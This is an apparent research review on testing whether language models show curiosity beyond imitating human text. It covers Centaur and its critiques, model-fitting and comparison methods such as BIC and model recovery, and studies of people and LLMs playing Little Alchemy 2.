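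Binz and colleagues assembled Psych-201, a collection of written transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. They compared the probabilities that base models and their post-trained versions gave to each response. The post-trained version predicted the responses less well in almost every pair. The average gap, measured in standard deviations, was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. Psychologists conventionally call a gap of around 0.2 small. But the gap is growing. Among instruction-following models in the Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Post-trained models also tend to give their top answer a higher probability, but this can't fully explain the gap, because their top answer also matched the human one less often.

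Shapira and colleagues compared 120 base models with post-trained models from the same developers on 10,050 human decisions in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. The base model's predictions correlated better with people's choices in 213 of 235 comparisons. Post-trained models did better when there was no history of earlier play, winning 57 of 71 comparisons on one-shot games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. In bargaining, they won the comparisons on the first round by 61 to 32 but lost those on later rounds by 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training pulls predictions towards what people approve of or what theory recommends, which makes them more accurate while people behave that way and less accurate once they start to retaliate or bluff.

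The older *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) found instead that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common kind of post-training, brought language models closer to human behaviour. The newer studies are better evidence because they compare base models with their post-trained counterparts on large sets of individual decisions. Still, the exceptions that Shapira and colleagues found matter for the four boxes, because opening one box in a fresh conversation is a one-shot choice. A base model may therefore understate how well imitation can explain that choice. A post-trained predictor might do better, but it would no longer be based on human text alone, and it could contain the drive that the experimenter is looking for.

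All these figures measure distance from people, not how far a model's choices have moved from those of its own base model. An experimenter can measure that shift directly on the menu. Suppose the subject opens D seven times in ten and each other box once in ten. Half the sum of the absolute differences between these rates and the base model's 0.40, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.25 is 0.45, so post-training would have shifted 45 per cent of the choices from one box to another.

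### Centaur

Centaur is the best-known predictor trained on human choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) made it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an open base model from Meta. Their training data, Psych-101, contained 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments, all rewritten as text. The training signal came only from the participants' responses, so Centaur learned to predict choices and not instructions. Fine-tuning left Llama's own parameters unchanged and added 0.15 per cent as many new ones.

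The main test used participants whom Binz and colleagues had kept out of the training data. They compared Centaur with plain Llama and with specialised cognitive models, which are formulas that psychologists designed for particular tasks. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood per response, for which lower is better:

| Test | Centaur | Plain Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
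| New participants in the training experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar planning task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice among three options with unknown rewards | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 0.64, compared with 0.57 for the specialised models. Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. Plain Llama, with no training on choices, came close to the specialised models on new participants, so even an ordinary base model can compete with a psychological formula. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the specialised models, however. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that researchers usually fit such models to each participant and then test them on that participant's other choices.

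Centaur's size matters little for experiments like those in its training data. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned fourteen smaller base models on Psych-101. With enough added parameters, one with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on new participants. On eighteen experiments from outside the training data, only three of the fourteen beat a plain Qwen3 base model with 14 billion parameters. Centaur itself did better on new tasks, with an average improvement of 0.28 standard deviations in Binz and colleagues' 2026 study. But Molinaro and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's choices of potions poorly. A fine-tuned predictor therefore isn't automatically better than a base model for an unfamiliar task such as the four boxes. A small sample of human choices on the same list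 would show which to use.

### What Centaur may be relying on

Several critics have asked whether Centaur's predictions of people's choices depend on understanding the task or on patterns in the sequence of choices. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) attribute much of its advantage to sequential patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate responses whatever the task. They found that Centaur still beat specialised models in some experiments when they removed the task altogether, and fell behind in others when they removed the history of choices.

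Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best. They deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when ordered to answer "J", although its predictions of people should have collapsed if it was following instructions. It also beat them on all four tasks with no instructions, and on two with only the choices left. Centaur predicted people significantly better with the original prompts in every case, so it was using some of the information that Liu and Ding removed.

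The replies so far have come mostly from outside the Centaur team, which had not answered questions about the critique when Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* appeared. The article quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who noted that Liu and Ding had tested only four tasks but thought they had done enough to "shift the burden of proof". The Centaur team's later result on new tasks is evidence against simple memorisation, but it doesn't show which parts of a prompt Centaur uses.

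Oh and Gobet tested that question on 27 experiments, using eight of their own Centaur-style models. They measured how much of a model's advantage over random guessing survived each change to the prompt:

- Without the instructions, 84 per cent of the advantage remained.
- With placeholders such as "some points" in place of what participants saw and the feedback they got, the models did worse than guessing, at −12 per cent.
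- With only the history of choices, they fell to −26 per cent.

Xie and Zhu's finding held for the two sequential tasks they had examined, but not on average. Shuffling the earlier trials changed predictions in a task where each question depended on the previous answer, but barely changed them in a task where the order carried no information. These results make it unlikely that the models, at least Oh and Gobet's, rely purely on a shortcut. However, the results may overstate how much the models rely on content, because the fine-tuned models had never seen prompts full of placeholders, and scores below chance suggest that the unfamiliar text skewed their predictions.

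A separate line of criticism concerns what happens when Centaur chooses for itself. A model can predict each next choice well by reading a person's earlier ones, yet behave quite unlike a person when it has to continue from its own. Namazova and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one of two options pays off 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, until the odds swap after 50 rounds. A formula that simply repeats the last choice predicts an adaptive player well, missing mainly the switch. Left to play alone, it sticks to one option and never adapts. Centaur predicted the choices in this game better than the post-trained Llama did, but when it played, it adapted less clearly, and in some runs not at all. (The choices to be predicted came from a standard learning formula, not from people.)

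Namazova and colleagues also ran Centaur on the horizon task, which is closer to curiosity. Participants choose between two options with uncertain rewards, and they explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model, but when it made its own choices, it did not show this difference. The Centaur paper, by Binz and colleagues, had reported a more favourable result. In its simulations of the same task, Centaur earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and showed a similar preference for the option with less information. Both findings can be right, because a model may explore about as much as people overall without adjusting to how many choices remain.

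Other critics object that Centaur lacks human limits. *Science* journalist O'Grady (2025) describes complaints that it recalls too many digits and responds at superhuman speed. *Centaur: A model without a theory* makes a similar case and adds that successful prediction isn't explanation. These are serious faults for psychology, but an imitation predictor for a language model has less need of human limits, because the language model can also reread a long record without forgetting any of it.

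A predictor doesn't always need training on human choices to fit them well. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave language models other than Centaur background information about a planning task without fine-tuning them on it. The models' fit to people's choices was comparable to Centaur's, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. An experimenter who can't fine-tune a predictor could try giving it background information instead.

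### Where imitation and curiosity overlap

People are curious, so a model that accurately predicts their choices already captures their curiosity. Centaur has no built-in formula for the value of information, yet in simulations by Binz and colleagues it favoured the less-known option about as much as people do. It learned this preference partly from the horizon task, which psychologists use to measure it. Psych-201 also includes experiments on novelty-driven exploration and on empowerment in a video game. A predictor trained on it would learn from studies designed to reveal the quantities in drive-based models.

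The same overlap appears in the menu. The base model gives its highest probability, 0.40, to A, the only box that offers information, and its second-highest to D, the only box that offers control. People who write about boxes tend to find mysteries and options interesting, so the base model can produce this ranking without a curiosity term.

This can mislead an experimenter who uses a weak imitation predictor. Suppose a language model has no drive to seek information and copies the base model's probabilities exactly. In 1,000 fresh conversations, it opens box A 400 times, B 200 times, C 150 times and D 250 times. A word-based predictor that rates the boxes about equally gets a log-likelihood of −1,386. The information-gain model, with its best weight of about 1.3, gets −1,332. An experimenter who compared only these two would report overwhelming evidence for information seeking. The base-model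 predictor fits best, at −1,320, because the choices were generated from its probabilities.

A predictor can also be too strong. If the experimenter fine-tunes it on the subject's own choices, it will learn to give D a probability of 0.70 whether the subject opened D out of curiosity, habit or obedience, leaving nothing for a drive-based model to explain. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues similarly that Centaur could model data from any domain of behaviour, including non-human data. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, as trained, was specific to humans. In a set of economic games, it predicted human responses with 64 per cent accuracy and an artificial agent's with 35 per cent. But the same architecture trained on the agent's responses might well have learned to predict them. Whether a predictor is an account of imitation depends on its training data, so the experimenter should train it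 only on data from people and finalise it before looking at the subject's choices.

The subject's choices can still influence the predictor through the transcript. If a language model has opened D five times in a long conversation, a base model that reads the record will predict a sixth, because patterns in text tend to continue. The predictor then scores well by copying the subject's preference. One check is to let the base model make its own choices from the start of the conversation and see whether it comes to prefer D. Using fresh conversations with a fixed record avoids the problem. A base model trained on web pages containing chatbot output may also have learned something about how chatbots choose, which is harder to remove.

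Even with a well-made predictor, a drive-based model can improve on imitation only where the language model behaves differently from people, for example by seeking information more strongly than they do or in places where they wouldn't bother. If a language model had a drive as strong as human curiosity and aimed at the same things, the imitation predictor would already predict its choices, so adding a curiosity term would not improve the fit even though the drive was real.

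## Fitting the models and comparing them

A curiosity model is only of interest if it improves on an imitation predictor, which already captures ordinary human curiosity. Testing this requires fitting both kinds of model to the same choices and checking that the procedure could have detected a difference. The steps below mostly follow Wilson and Collins's advice for human data, with additions for language models.

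### From choices to a fitted weight

The experimenter first logs every menu and every choice. For a language model, the log should contain the exact prompt, the order and labels of the options, the model version, the temperature and any reasoning setting. It should also include answers that didn't name a valid option.

The next step is to compute each option's score using only what the language model could have known before it chose. This excludes the outcome of the choice being predicted and anything missing from the prompt. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used an inspection game to study strategic reasoning. The language models played 150 rounds but saw only the latest ten. Using round 1 to compute the scores for round 100 would therefore assume that the models remembered a round they could no longer see.

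Suppose a new subject gets the menu describing the boxes' contents in 100 fresh conversations, with the order shuffled each time. The subject opens A 45 times, B 20, C 15 and D 20. On this menu, the information gain is 0.531 bits for A and zero for the rest, as calculated earlier. The maximum likelihood estimate is the softmax weight that makes the observed choices most probable. The log-likelihood is −138.6 at a weight of 0, which is random choice. It rises to −130.9 at a weight of 1, peaks at −129.2 near 1.7 and falls to −135.2 at 3.

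With fixed scores and one weight there is only one peak, so a simple search finds it. A model that also estimates how fast the chooser learns can have several peaks, and the search may stop at the wrong one. Wilson and Collins recommend repeating the search from many random starting points and keeping the best result. They also treat a fitted value at the edge of its permitted range as a possible warning. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) fitted choice models to people and to language-model agents in a game where larger rewards carried a greater risk of attack by a predator. The fitted appetite for risk was at its upper limit for 5 per cent of the people and 29 per cent of the agents, so the experimenters' choice of limit partly determined the estimates for those agents.

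### Comparing the fits

A model with more adjustable weights will almost always fit the data used to set them better. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, penalises each one:

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + number of fitted parameters × ln(number of choices)

A lower Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is better. With 100 choices, the penalty is 4.6 per parameter, so an extra weight has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 2.3 to lower the BIC.

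Held-out likelihood addresses the same problem directly. The experimenter fits the weights to some of the episodes and adds up the log probabilities that the fitted model assigns to the choices in the others. *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* argues for this kind of test in people, on the grounds that parameters fitted to one data set should predict the same person's later behaviour. An episode should contain all the choices that depend on one another. If a language model makes ten choices in one conversation, the later ones depend on the earlier ones, so all ten stay on the same side of the split. To support a claim about menus in general, the experimenter has to hold out whole menus.

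In the example, each conversation has one choice, so we can leave out each choice in turn and predict it from the other 99. The table also includes a combined model, described below.

| Model | Fitted weight | Log-likelihood | BIC | Held-out log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | none | −138.6 | 277.3 | −138.6 |
| Imitation | none | −129.6 | 259.2 | −129.6 |
| Information gain | 1.7 | −129.2 | 263.1 | −130.3 |
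| Imitation and information gain | 0.39 | −129.1 | 262.8 | −130.1 |

The curiosity model easily beats random choice. Its log-likelihood is also slightly higher than that of imitation, but its weight was tuned to these choices, while the imitation probabilities (0.40, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.25) came from a base model with no access to them. After the BIC penalty for the weight, imitation is better by 3.9 points. It is also better on held-out choices, by a smaller margin. The base model may have billions of parameters, but they don't add to the BIC penalty because the experimenter didn't fit any of them to the subject's choices.

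### Adding curiosity to imitation

Comparing the two models separately doesn't settle whether the subject has some curiosity beyond what it shares with human writers. For that, the experimenter fits a model that contains both:

P(option) = imitation probability × exp(weight × information gain) ÷ sum of the same product over all options

With a weight of 0, the model is the imitation predictor. A positive weight means that the subject favours informative options more than the imitation predictor predicts, and a negative weight means that it favours them less. The best weight for the 100 choices is 0.39, with a standard error of 0.38. It raises the log-likelihood from −129.6 to −129.1. This gain of 0.5 for one parameter is below the 1.9 required by a conventional test at the 5 per cent level and the 2.3 required by BIC, so adding curiosity does not detectably improve the fit here.

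This added-value test is the right one because the two explanations overlap and can both be true. The information-gain model beat random choice largely because people also prefer A, so its fitted weight of 1.7 combined human-like curiosity with any additional curiosity. The combined model attributes to imitation whatever imitation can predict and estimates only the remainder.

The test can also detect curiosity that comparing only the separate models would obscure. Suppose another subject combines imitation with information seeking, at a weight of 1. It would open A about 53 per cent of the time, B 16, C 12 and D 20. For 100 choices in those proportions, information gain alone and imitation alone are practically tied, with BICs of 245.8 and 246.3. The combined model has the lowest BIC, at 243.8. An experimenter who fitted only the separate models would have to call the result undecided, even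 though the subject was using both strategies.

In the original example, though, the test had little chance of finding anything. A model that gave each box exactly the share of choices it received would have a log-likelihood of −128.8. Imitation is already within 0.8 of that maximum, so no additional score could have gained the required 1.9. The experimenter therefore can't conclude that the subject's curiosity exactly matches the human kind. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise in A's share from 40 to 45 per cent, the experimenter would need about 760 choices.

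### Testing the procedure on simulated choices

Before interpreting a fit, the experimenter should test the fitting procedure on data for which the right answer is known. Parameter recovery tests the weights by simulating choices at a chosen weight, fitting the model to them and comparing the fitted weight with the chosen one. If the true weight for information gain is 1.7, weights fitted to sets of 100 choices will mostly fall between 0.9 and 2.5.

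Recovery gets worse at high weights. A weight of 10 gives A a probability of 0.985, and in about 23 per cent of data sets all 100 choices will be A, which makes the best-fitting weight infinite. Okada and colleagues encountered choices without variation in practice. When they gave agents either of two strongly cautious personas, every agent stayed at the safest location on every trial. The procedure returned zero for all three fitted parameters, including the learning rate, even though how quickly the agents would have learned can't be estimated from choices that never change.

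Model recovery checks the comparison itself. The experimenter simulates data from each model, fits all the models to every data set and counts how often the true one wins. For sets of 100 choices from the four-box menu, with BIC as the judge, the approximate results are:

| Choices simulated from | Imitation wins | Information gain wins | Random choice wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 93% | 4% | 3% |
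| Information gain, weight 1.7 | 54% | 45% | 1% |

The procedure identifies imitation reliably but misses information gain more than half the time, because both models give A a high probability and differ mainly in how they divide the other choices among B, C and D. With 400 choices, BIC would identify information gain nearly nine times in ten.

A reliable row in such a table can still mislead. Wilson and Collins distinguish the chance that a model wins if it produced the data from the chance that it produced the data if it wins. In a simulation with five models of a gambling task, their simplest model won every time it had produced the data, but it also won often when it hadn't, so a win meant only a 54 per cent chance that it had. Their most complex model won on only 30 per cent of the data sets it produced, but a win meant a 97 per cent chance that it had produced the data. On the four-box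 menu, if imitation and information gain were equally likely beforehand, a win for imitation would raise the chance that it produced the data to only about 63 per cent.

Recovery also depends on the weights used in the simulations. When Wilson and Collins raised the weights in the same five models, the simulated choices became less random and the models became much easier to tell apart. The experimenter should therefore run recovery before collecting data, to see whether the menu can separate the models at all, and again afterwards, with weights close to the fitted ones.

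### Simulating from the winner

BIC only ranks the models that the experimenter included, so the best of them may still be poor. The last step is to simulate choices from the top-ranked model, using its fitted weights, and compare them with the subject's. Wilson and Collins illustrate the need for this with an example from Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin's *The importance of falsification in computational cognitive modeling* (2017). As in the similar game described earlier, a model that merely repeated past choices fitted an adaptive learner well but could not adapt when simulated. It even fitted better than a model that stayed after a win and switched after a loss. Wilson and Collins conclude that the repeating model should be discarded, but that the other model must be missing something important because it fitted worse.

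Sohail and colleagues found the same kind of failure in a language model. In their inspection game, an employee chooses each round whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. A model that learns the value of each action from its rewards fit DeepSeek's choices best, but it worked in 66 per cent of simulated rounds, while DeepSeek worked in only 1.4 per cent. When the fitted model predicted DeepSeek's choices one round at a time, its predictions were based on DeepSeek's real history, which was almost entirely shirking. In simulation, it generated its own history and drifted towards work. For the human players, the best-fitting model produced a work rate of 35 per cent, close to the actual 34. GPT-5's best-fitting model adequately reproduced how often GPT-5 worked, but not how often it changed its choice, which was 43 per cent in simulation and 53 per cent in the game.

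The experimenter should decide in advance which patterns a model must reproduce and how closely. Sohail and colleagues accepted a simulated rate only if more than 97.5 per cent of its estimated distribution lay within five percentage points of the real rate. In *Altered predictive control during memory suppression in PTSD*, the researchers required models to reproduce a fall in unwanted memories over four blocks of trials, and they simulated an experiment of the same size to see which models could.

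Simulating from the imitation predictor gives, on average, 40 openings of A, 20 of B, 15 of C and 25 of D. The subject's 45 openings of A and 20 of D are each about one standard deviation away, so the imitation predictor passes. The information-gain model also passes, with 45 openings of A and about 18 of each other box. Random choice fails badly on A. A single menu with one choice per conversation is too easy a test to separate imitation from information gain, because a model only needs to get four shares about right. A long conversation is a harder test because the model must also produce realistic repetition and switching.

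### How fits go wrong

Two weights can't be estimated separately when their scores rise and fall together. Without noise, for example, weights on surprise and information gain of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 predict exactly the same choices. Partial overlap is harder to notice, but it usually produces large standard errors, or simulations in which one recovered weight tends to be too high when the other is too low, even though the true weights were drawn independently. On the four-box menu, information gain has a correlation of 0.86 with the log of the imitation probability. Much of the apparent preference for information therefore disappears when the model includes imitation, and the weight on information gain falls from 1.7 to 0.39.

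It is also a mistake to treat many runs of one language model as many subjects. Methods built for people assume that individuals differ, and some estimate the share of people that each computational model explains best. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) estimated these shares at 0.43 and 0.41 for the two leading models of how people learned categories. A split like this may reflect different strategies among people, but may be noise when the subjects are copies of one language model. For example, if information gain at a weight of 1.7 generated every choice in thirty runs of 100 choices each, the runs would look like about 14 curious subjects and 16 imitators.

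Because the agents don't really differ, their fitted weights vary very little. Sohail and colleagues estimated almost no variation between agents in any of their language-model groups in the inspection game, and their fits were unstable when they began with the same assumptions as for people. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) simulated 30 "LLM-participants" per condition and asked them how various wins and losses would feel. When each participant rated all the outcomes in one prompt, the 30 fitted curves shared only a few slopes.

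The problem is most extreme at temperature 0, where the 100 conversations repeat one answer, apart from any effect of shuffling the boxes. If a subject opens A in all 100, the combined model's log-likelihood is 91.6 higher than the imitation model's. More runs would increase this advantage without adding evidence about other menus. Resampling whole menus and wordings gives a better estimate of the uncertainty.

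A low softmax weight in a language model may only reflect a high sampling temperature, though psychologists often interpret a low weight as random exploration, meaning that the chooser varies its choices in order to learn. To tell the two apart, the experimenter can hold the temperature fixed and see whether choices become more varied when exploring is more useful. Temperature can also affect comparisons between language models. Sohail and colleagues ran GPT-5 at temperature 1, the only value OpenAI allowed, and the other models at 0, so differences in randomness between GPT-5 and the others may come from the settings.

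Temperature can also create false evidence of curiosity. Suppose a subject copies the base model exactly but samples at a temperature of 0.5, so it opens A 56 per cent of the time instead of 40. The combined model fits this with a curiosity weight of 1.2 and gains 5.3 in log-likelihood, well above the threshold. Raising the imitation probabilities to a fitted power before adding the curiosity term corrects the error. In this case the power would be 2 and the curiosity weight 0. The power counts as an extra parameter in BIC.

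Order effects can similarly make a subject seem curious when it isn't. If the boxes always appear in the order A, B, C, D, the base model in the example gives A a probability of 0.55. A subject that copies the base model would seem curious when compared with the imitation probabilities averaged over all orders, with a curiosity weight of 1.1 and a gain of 4.6. A curiosity weight that changes when the boxes move is a sign of this problem. Shuffling the boxes helps, and so does adding a separate weight for position. Wilson and Collins simulated learners that preferred one side and found that including this preference in the model made estimates of the learning rate and softmax weight much more accurate.

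A model's earlier answers can also affect its later ones. When Marks and Vollberg showed two language models their own previous ratings, the relation between money and reported feeling became more linear. The curve's exponent rose from 0.16–0.20 to 0.34–0.56, where 1 is a straight line. Choices from one long conversation may therefore require different weights from choices made separately.

Correcting for unequal numbers of parameters is easy when the experimenter counts them all. Sohail and colleagues had people and language models play rock-paper-scissors, and compared models of how players anticipate an opponent. The five-parameter model had the best raw fit in every group, but after the correction, simpler models scored best in two of the four groups. In one of those two groups, GPT-5, the five-parameter model and a three-parameter model fitted about equally well.

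BIC doesn't count every kind of flexibility. Marks and Vollberg tested whether a language model's ratings of how outcomes would feel could explain its gambles. For Kimi K2.5, in the condition where it saw its earlier answers, a choice model based on each simulated participant's own ratings beat standard models by 408 BIC points. But those standard models used one set of parameters for all participants, and the advantage disappeared when Marks and Vollberg fitted the standard kind of model to each participant separately. An experimenter who tries four curiosity scores, or five prompts for the base model, and reports only the best is also using flexibility that BIC doesn't count. Scoring the reported version once on a fresh set of choices would expose this.

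Finally, log-likelihoods are comparable only if the experimenter calculates them all in the same way. Okada and colleagues compared their language-model agents with 764 people from an earlier experiment, whose published fits stored the likelihoods of two of the models under two different schemes. In those fits, a model in which players take account of their partner's preferences was the best for 90 per cent of people. When Okada and colleagues recomputed everyone's likelihoods under a single scheme, the same model was still the best for most people, but the figure fell to 68 per cent. The figure for the agents was 53 per cent, so the mismatch in schemes had more than doubled the apparent difference between people and agents.

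A similar slip could reverse the result for the four boxes. Suppose the base model puts 90 per cent of its probability on the four valid letters and the experimenter forgets to rescale. Each choice then lowers imitation's log-likelihood by an extra 0.105, and the total drops from −129.6 to −140.1, below that of random choice. The curiosity model would appear to fit much better. The experimenter can guard against this by scoring every model with the same program and checking that each model's probabilities sum to one on every menu.

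Even with consistent scoring, a fit to one subject's choices can't be compared with a fit to another's. Okada and colleagues' best model had an average BIC of 417 for agents and 630 for people, but this doesn't mean it describes agents better. In an example from Wilson and Collins, a model assigns higher probabilities to the choices of a quite different learner than to choices it generated itself, because the other learner is less random.

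## Empowerment and uncertainty in the game Little Alchemy 2

The closest existing case of fitting drive-based models to a language model's exploration uses the computer game Little Alchemy 2. Psychologists had already fitted the same models to nearly 30,000 human players, so there is also a human benchmark.

A player starts with four elements (water, fire, earth and air) and combines two at a time. Water and fire make steam, and fire and earth make lava. Each new element joins the player's inventory and can be used in later combinations. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs (1.3 per cent) produce anything. The start is easy because all ten pairs of the first four elements work, but the share of working pairs falls as the inventory grows.

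### How people play

In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) analysed 4,691,033 attempts by 29,493 people who played online in June 2019. On average, players made 158 attempts and found 51 elements. Nine found all 720 elements. Nobody paid the players, and some played for thousands of rounds.

Brändle and colleagues scored each pair of elements in two ways. The first score is an uncertainty bonus, which they calculated for each element and then added up for the pair:

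uncertainty of an element = √(log(attempts so far) ÷ (times the player has used the element + 1))

After 100 attempts, an element the player has never used scores 2.15, and one used 24 times scores 0.43. Like the bonus for rarely opened boxes, this score is based on past uses and doesn't estimate what the player would learn.

The second score is a version of empowerment:

empowerment of a pair = P(pair works) × sum over results of P(result) × number of elements that the result can help to make

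The element "human" can help to make 83 others, while "alien" leads only to "UFO". Suppose a player thinks there is an even chance that life and clay make a human, and the same chance that life and space make an alien. The first pair then scores 41.5 and the second 0.5. These scores are expected counts. The formal definition of empowerment uses a logarithm and measures in bits, which would make the gap between human and alien much smaller.

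Players don't know the recipes when they start, so Brändle and colleagues had to approximate what a player might expect. They turned the name of each element into a word vector, a list of 300 numbers that represents how a word is used. The vectors came from fastText, a program that had learned them from Wikipedia articles. They then trained one small neural network to predict from the vectors which pairs of elements combine, and another to predict the result. They trained both networks on part of the game's recipe list and used the predictions only for pairs outside that part.

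A player with 51 elements can make 1,326 pairs. To keep the analysis manageable, Brändle and colleagues compared each chosen pair with one other, drawn at random from those the player could have tried. They used logistic regression to estimate how well the differences in the pairs' scores predicted which one the player had chosen. This is the softmax rule with two options and a separate weight for each score. The best model had a weight of 0.38 on empowerment and 0.22 on uncertainty. If two pairs were equal on uncertainty and one was a unit higher on empowerment, the player would choose that one about 59 per cent of the time.

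The weight on uncertainty is hard to interpret. In model recovery, Brändle and colleagues could not fully distinguish uncertainty-guided choices from random ones. In simulated play, the uncertainty model also did only marginally better than random choice. A version of the empowerment model given the true recipes found more elements than people did.

A preference for pairs that work could inflate the weight on empowerment. A pair that fails can't be empowering, so a player who only wants the next discovery will also tend to choose pairs with high empowerment. To address this, Brändle and colleagues first matched each successful choice with an alternative that would also have succeeded, and each failed choice with one that would also have failed. Empowerment still predicted the choices, with a weight of 0.08. They then added the estimated chance of success as a separate score, and the weight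 on empowerment was 0.12. These analyses calculated empowerment differently from the main one, so the weights aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the original 0.38 came from a preference for pairs that work.

People were also more likely to keep playing after discovering elements with many uses, and less likely to keep playing after success in itself. Only interest kept them playing, so this is some evidence that they cared about what their discoveries made possible.

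### When the names mean nothing

Brändle and colleagues then built two smaller games from the recipes of the original Little Alchemy. Tiny Alchemy kept the familiar names and pictures. Tiny Pixels used the same recipes but had scrambled pictures and names such as "Vode" and "Froint". Players of either game earned ten cents for each element they found.

| Game | Players | Payment | Weight on empowerment | Weight on uncertainty |
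|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little Alchemy 2 | 29,493 | None | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Tiny Alchemy | 97 | $0.10 per element | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Tiny Pixels | 98 | $0.10 per element | −0.05 | 0.09 |

In Tiny Pixels, which lacks meaningful names, players no longer preferred empowering combinations. They also found far fewer elements, 28 on average compared with 89 in Tiny Alchemy. The result shows that people need to know what the words mean to choose empowering pairs in this game, but it doesn't show whether their motive changed. Brändle and colleagues describe the drive for empowerment as "eliminated" in this version, but players may have wanted useful elements just as much and had no way to tell that a "Vode" is useful.

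In a later study, *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists*, Brändle, Kessler, Ruggeri and colleagues (2024) found that children relied less on empowerment and more on uncertainty than adults did, and that the difference shrank with age. A follow-up experiment indicated that the children were using a different strategy, and that the result was not explained by differences in knowledge, such as what children and adults expect stone and mud to make. Similarly, a language model may have a low weight on empowerment because it doesn't know which elements are useful or because it doesn't act on what it knows.

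### Language models at the same game

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, NeurIPS 2025) tested five language models on the game: two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and DeepSeek-R1. All five date from mid-2024 to January 2025, so the results may not hold for the models of late 2026.

On each of 500 trials, the language model received the rules, its current inventory and the record of earlier attempts, and answered with two elements. Pan and colleagues ran each model five times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), except that o1 allowed only a temperature of 1. The average numbers of elements found were:

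| Player | Elements found |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 |
| o1 | 177 |

Only o1 and DeepSeek-R1, the two models that produced long reasoning before answering, beat people. The human figure is an imperfect benchmark because it came from Brändle and colleagues' online players, who could stop whenever they liked. They made 158 attempts on average, less than a third as many as each language model made.

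Pan and colleagues then fitted the choices with a regression on empowerment and uncertainty. The weights on empowerment were near zero for most of the language models, but o1's was higher than people's. They conclude that the traditional models, those without long reasoning, were guided mainly by uncertainty in their exploration, while people balanced the two. They also tried telling GPT-4o to reason step by step, check its past attempts and make more varied combinations. It found 43 elements on average, which was not a statistically significant improvement, though with so few runs the test could easily have missed a real improvement.

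The finding about uncertainty is weak because the score detects uncertainty seeking poorly. Brändle and colleagues had already struggled to distinguish uncertainty seeking from random choice, and temperature makes the problem worse for language models. At higher temperatures, the models repeated fewer failed combinations and tried more new ones, most of which also failed. Pan and colleagues interpret this as a change in uncertainty-driven exploration that left empowerment unaffected, but more varied random draws would produce the same change without uncertainty seeking.

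In its written reasoning on trial 200, when it had 48 elements in its inventory, DeepSeek-R1 went through earlier failures and noted that it had not yet tried city with water. It wrote that the result "could be 'port' or 'harbor'", but that it didn't know whether the game had such a recipe. The pair failed. The reasoning describes a search for an untried pair that would work, based on what the words mean, and doesn't mention what a port would make possible afterwards. Written reasoning isn't a reliable guide to what caused a choice, but here it fits success seeking at least as well as empowerment.

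### Uncertainty early, empowerment late

Pan and colleagues also looked for the two scores inside Llama 3.1 70B. The model processes text through 80 layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. On each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the layer's activity as a set of features, few of which should be active at once. They then searched each layer's features for the one that correlated best with each score.

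The correlation with choice peaked at layer 1, with uncertainty at layer 2 (r = 0.73), and with empowerment at layer 72 (r = 0.55). Pan and colleagues infer that the language model "thinks too fast", choosing before it has computed which elements are empowering.

These correlations are too large to be explained by chance from searching many features. With 500 independent trials, the best of the 8,192 features in a layer would reach a correlation of only about 0.17 by chance. But trials within a game aren't independent, and both scores change as the game goes on, so a feature that tracks the length of the record could correlate with either score.

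The early peak for uncertainty may also have a simple explanation: the uncertainty score depends on how often the player has used an element, and the prompt lists every past use, so an early layer may only encode how often a word has appeared. The peak for the choice at layer 1 is harder to interpret as a decision, since a single layer can do little to compare the elements in the inventory.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether the features affect behaviour. When they set the feature most related to uncertainty to zero in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the model found far fewer elements. Even small adjustments to this feature left the model unable to play properly. Removing or rescaling the empowerment feature also tended to reduce performance, and strengthening it did not help.

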